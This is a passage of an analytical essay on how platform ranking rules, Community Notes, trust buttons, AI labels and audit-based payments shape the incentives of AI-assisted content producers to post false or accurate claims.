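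Pagan and colleagues describe this as a penalty on both negative emotion and novelty. But they set the novelty penalty's decay rate to zero, so every eligible statement received the same penalty regardless of its age. The whole reduction therefore came from tone.

The statements also stayed the same during the simulation, whereas AI producers would rewrite theirs. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, more than a third of angry texts were no longer mainly angry after a single rewrite for human readers. A penalty on tone can't distinguish false posts from true ones once they are equally calm.

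Penalizing emotional posts would also reduce the reach of true warnings. Suppose a platform multiplies each post's reach by $e^{-kC}$, where $C$ is the post's emotional score. Given the average scores above, $k$ must be about 0.31 to cancel a 5% advantage for false posts. An accurate report of a dangerous flood that scored 0.8 would then reach 12% fewer people than the average true post. A false post rewritten to score 0.379, the average for true posts, would keep its full 5% advantage.

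*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* proposes targeting quick reactions instead, which make up an unusually large share of engagement with low-credibility sources. The test used a reconstruction of X's recommender, not X itself, and most of the evidence concerns the credibility of sources rather than the truth of claims. A producer could adapt by writing longer posts, or ones that provoke arguments, so that people react less quickly.

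*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) comes closer to rewarding accuracy. The method reorders a platform's existing feed to raise the expected credibility of what users see while keeping engagement about the same. That should appeal to platforms, but it can help only as far as the credibility scores are accurate. Producers would have a strong incentive to learn what raises a score, such as citing well-known outlets whether or not those outlets support the claim.

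A chronological feed doesn't use scores. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates from a model of Twitter-style sharing that switching everyone to a chronological feed would reduce retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, though engagement rose in a third of the simulated runs. The paper also cites a seven-week field experiment on X, in which people who moved from the chronological feed to the platform's own ranking engaged more. Higher engagement gives platforms a reason to keep their own rankings.

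Showing posts in chronological order would weaken selection for engagement, but it would reward accounts for posting more often. An account that posts every half hour would take up 48 times as much of its followers' feeds as one that posts daily. That pace would exhaust a human writer, but an AI producer paying a cent per post could sustain it for 48 cents a day.

### How much Community Notes achieve

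Corrections apply to a particular claim, so they come closer to rewarding accuracy than most ranking rules do. Under X's system, a Community Note appears on a post only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. According to the think tank ISD, YouTube began piloting a similar system in 2024, Meta launched its own version in April 2025, and TikTok followed with one that supplements its existing fact-checking.

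*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews four years of research and reports that a visible note reduces a post's reposts by nearly 50% and its replies and quotes by more than 30%. The University of Rochester describes a study of 264,600 posts that compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes scored just below it. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when the public could see the note.

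But most notes arrive late or never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote on whether it was helpful took another 7.2 hours. Of the notes, 87.9% never received enough votes for a verdict.

A rough calculation shows that a note's effect depends heavily on how soon it appears. If a post's rate of reposting halves every six hours, the post has received 87% of its eventual reposts after 17.6 hours. A note that then halves the remainder reduces the post's total by 6.5%. If one false post in eight received a visible note, the average false post would lose about 0.8%, enough to cancel an advantage of that size but not one of 5%. If notes appeared after three hours, the average loss would be 4.4%, which would almost cancel a 5% advantage. The six-hour halving time is invented, and the calculation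 leaves out deletions, which would add to the effect.

People often dispute misleading posts on X long before a Community Note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of misleading posts with notes had already received a comment that checked or disputed the claim. By the time a first note typically appeared, posts that ended up with a visible note had a median of 15.5 such comments, compared with 4 for posts that nobody had proposed a note for. A platform could use these comments to decide what to check first. But if it demoted posts based on the comments alone, producers could get a rival's accurate post demoted by posting many fake corrections.

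*Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to help write and evaluate notes. That would address the delay, provided the models correct more mistakes than they make.

### Corrected posts and uncorrected producers

Even a fact-checking note that appears quickly may not change what an account posts next. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared accounts whose posts received a visible note with accounts that had similar posts but whose notes stayed hidden.

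After their first note, the corrected authors posted 0.1% less than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% less to 2.6% more. Chuai and colleagues also found no significant overall change in how many misleading posts the corrected authors wrote.

Among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts a GPT model had rated as most misleading, posting rose 10.2% after a note. Their misleading posts may also have increased, by about 8.3%, though that estimate is less certain. The notes were not randomly assigned. The result for this group comes from comparing many kinds of account, but it survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

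If the increase is real, it could outweigh the benefit of the notes. An account that publishes 10.2% more posts gets more total engagement unless the notes reduce its average engagement per post by more than 9.3%.

Readers seem to do little to punish corrected accounts either. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* cites research in which notes did not meaningfully reduce an author's follower count, and other research in which small accounts often gained followers after receiving one. In the earlier condition for honesty to be the better strategy, $qhT > g$, notes increase $q$, the share of readers who learn the truth, but seem to do little to increase $h$ and $T$, which measure how many of those readers hold it against the source and for how long. A platform could itself reduce the reach of an account's next posts after several notes. An operator with fifty accounts could still switch to another,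 unless new accounts also started with limited reach.

Notes appeal to platforms because volunteers write them, the ranking metric can stay as it is, and the company does not have to decide what is true. Because opponents must agree on them, notes are hardest to obtain on divisive subjects, where some producers have the most to gain from falsehood.

### Buttons for trust and distrust

Producers can't tell from a "like" whether readers believed a post. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to simulated platforms in six experiments with 951 participants. Participants separated true posts from false ones better with these buttons than with likes and dislikes. People who received trust and distrust feedback then shared more true posts relative to false ones.

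Unlike most of the other rules, this one changes the reward for the people who post. If a platform built trust into its ranking metric, selection for engagement would favour content that readers judge to be accurate. The rule would work best on claims that ordinary readers can assess, and worst on the casualty figures and technical details that they can't.

AI producers would adapt by sounding trustworthy, as Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewritten texts already did with their moderate tone. Partisan readers might also press "trust" for their own side, and an operator could have its other accounts do the same. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, would make both harder. The experiments did not include producers who were paid for trust, so their results can't show how long the benefit would last.

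### What platforms penalise now

Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, surveyed the platforms' measures against AI content in August 2026.

| Platform | Measure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Limits payment for AI-made rip-offs of other creators' content | Copying |
| X | Limits payment for AI-generated deepfakes | AI origin and deception |
| Snapchat | No longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed | AI origin |
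| Pinterest | Lets users reduce the amount of AI content they see | AI origin |
| TikTok | Expanded its labels and its lessons for users about AI | AI origin |
| Reddit | Acts more strictly against AI-generated spam | Spam |
| LinkedIn | Lets users report comments as AI slop | Users' opinion of quality |
| Instagram | Lets users refuse AI remixes of their posts | Consent |

Only X's rule has much to do with accuracy, and it doesn't cover real footage with a false caption, which was the most common kind of misleading media in the Community Notes data. The other platforms' rules could reduce the amount of AI content or make it less repetitive without making it more accurate.

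A penalty on all AI content can't make AI producers more honest by itself. If accurate and inaccurate AI posts both lose 20% of their reach, neither gains an advantage over the other. The feed's average accuracy would rise only if the human posts that replaced them were more accurate. A penalty that depends on detection may even favour producers who deceive their readers, because they are probably more willing to hide their use of AI.

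Rules against copying can also unintentionally encourage fabrication. A producer who can't earn money from someone else's video has to change something, and a model can do that with little effort. Inventing a new detail is one of the easiest ways to make factual content original.

Platforms have mixed motives in regulating AI content. Hutchinson argues that they overestimated how much audiences would want it and now need to restrict it to keep people connected with one another. Yet these companies still encourage the use of AI.

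### When producers would admit to using AI

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models rules that require creators to label AI content themselves. Meta and YouTube have had such rules since 2024, while X, Reddit and Bluesky had not adopted them. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden markers in the file, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to disclose deepfakes.

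In the model, viewers value content less once they see an AI label. A creator who hides the use of AI avoids this loss but risks a penalty and a further loss of trust if the platform finds out. The trade-off can be simplified to one line. Let $f$ be the fraction of earnings that a label costs, $d$ the chance of detection and $\ell$ the fraction that a detected creator loses. Disclosure pays if

$$f < d\,\ell$$

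If a label reduces a producer's payoff by 10% and the platform detects 80% of unlabeled AI content, the loss from being caught must be more than 12.5% for labeling to be the better choice. If the platform detects only 20%, the loss must be more than 50%. Detection may get harder as models improve, and Chaimanowong notes that producers can remove some hidden markers just by taking a screenshot.

Wu and colleagues found that requiring disclosure of AI use is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. When AI content is poor, labels mainly discourage people from using AI. When it is very good, labels drive viewers away from content they would have valued. As AI improves, the most profitable policy therefore shifts from strict enforcement to partial enforcement and finally to none. A platform acting in its own interest might thus stop enforcing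 labels just as AI content becomes hardest to recognise. Laws could prevent that, but regulators would also struggle to detect AI content.

The condition above doesn't include accuracy, so neither labels nor general suspicion of AI gives producers a reason to check their facts. Labels could still help if they prompted readers to check claims.

### Paying for accuracy

A platform can influence professional producers more through payment than through labels, at least those who live on what it pays them. Payment rules have little effect on operators who make their money selling supplements or who want to sway an election.

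The bonus that Chaimanowong proposes for content in short supply depends only on earnings, so the platform doesn't have to detect AI. The bonus can raise the platform's profit, and it leaves more human work for training future models. But because it doesn't depend on accuracy, a false story on a neglected subject would earn the same bonus as a true one. If falsehood drew extra engagement, the false story would qualify more easily.

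A platform that could measure accuracy would still have to decide how to divide the money. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies contests in which a platform ranks producers by quality and rewards them by rank. If there are three producers and an item of quality $q$ costs $q^2$ to make, the paper's formulas give the following averages in equilibrium.

| How the platform divides the reward | Quality of everything published | Quality of what users see |
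|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best item | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Half each to the best two | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Giving the whole reward to the winner is better for the platform's users, but sharing it raises the average quality of what is published, because producers who doubt they can win still have a reason to try. If quality means accuracy, winner-take-all rewards would suit readers, and shared rewards would suit a company that trains its models on everything published. Neither helps accuracy if the platform ranks by engagement, because producers then compete on engagement however the platform divides the money.

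A platform can measure accuracy by checking a random sample of posts. Suppose it holds back producers' earnings for a month and has fact-checkers audit one post in 200. If a false claim raises a post's earnings by 5%, the claim stops being profitable once the penalty exceeds $0.05/0.005$, or ten posts' pay. This assumes that the checkers catch every false claim in the posts they audit. If they catch half, the penalty has to exceed 20 posts' pay. The platform would need to hold at least that much of each account's money, or operators would abandon the accounts that failed.

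Producers would probably respond by making claims that nobody can check, or by exaggerating without saying anything false. Both would be harder to punish, so the rule would work best for concrete claims such as figures, quotations and events. The platform would also have to pay fact-checkers and would lose some of its commission on the popular falsehoods it discouraged. Wu and colleagues put the usual commission at 30 to 45% of what content earns. Advertisers who don't want to appear next to hoaxes might make up some of the loss.

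### Testing rules on simulated users

Because platforms rarely let outsiders change the rules for everyone, researchers have begun to test reforms in simulations. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow one another. Even this platform developed partisan clusters, a small elite that received most of the attention, and an advantage for extreme voices. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms, including a chronological feed and a ranking that favoured posts able to bridge political divides. The improvements were modest, and some reforms eased one problem but worsened another.

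The result suggests that a reform can backfire through the network. Reposts bring an account new followers, who then see and repost its later content, so reordering a feed may leave much of this process intact. But the simulation was about polarisation and attention, not accuracy, and its agents may not behave like people. On Moltbook, agents almost never downvoted and often commented without addressing the post. A reform that relied on disapproval would look useless with such agents, even if it worked well with people.

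Researchers disagree about how much such simulations can show. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) cites a paper that argues in its title that researchers should stop drawing scientific claims from them without "robustness audits", which would check whether the results hold when the set-up changes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) attributes their appeal to problems with other methods: browser extensions are expensive to build and need willing users, platforms increasingly restrict access to their data, and it is hard to give mock platforms as much engaging content as real ones.

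Simulations could still show how producers adapt, which the browser experiments can't. Such a simulation would need AI producers that revise their prompts after every round, a ranking rule that applies to the whole audience, and real people to choose among the posts. Researchers could then fact-check the posts from the first and fiftieth rounds. A rule that rewards accuracy should widen the lead of true posts over false ones. A rule that penalises only tone should work at first, then lose its effect as the producers learn to write false posts in a calm tone.
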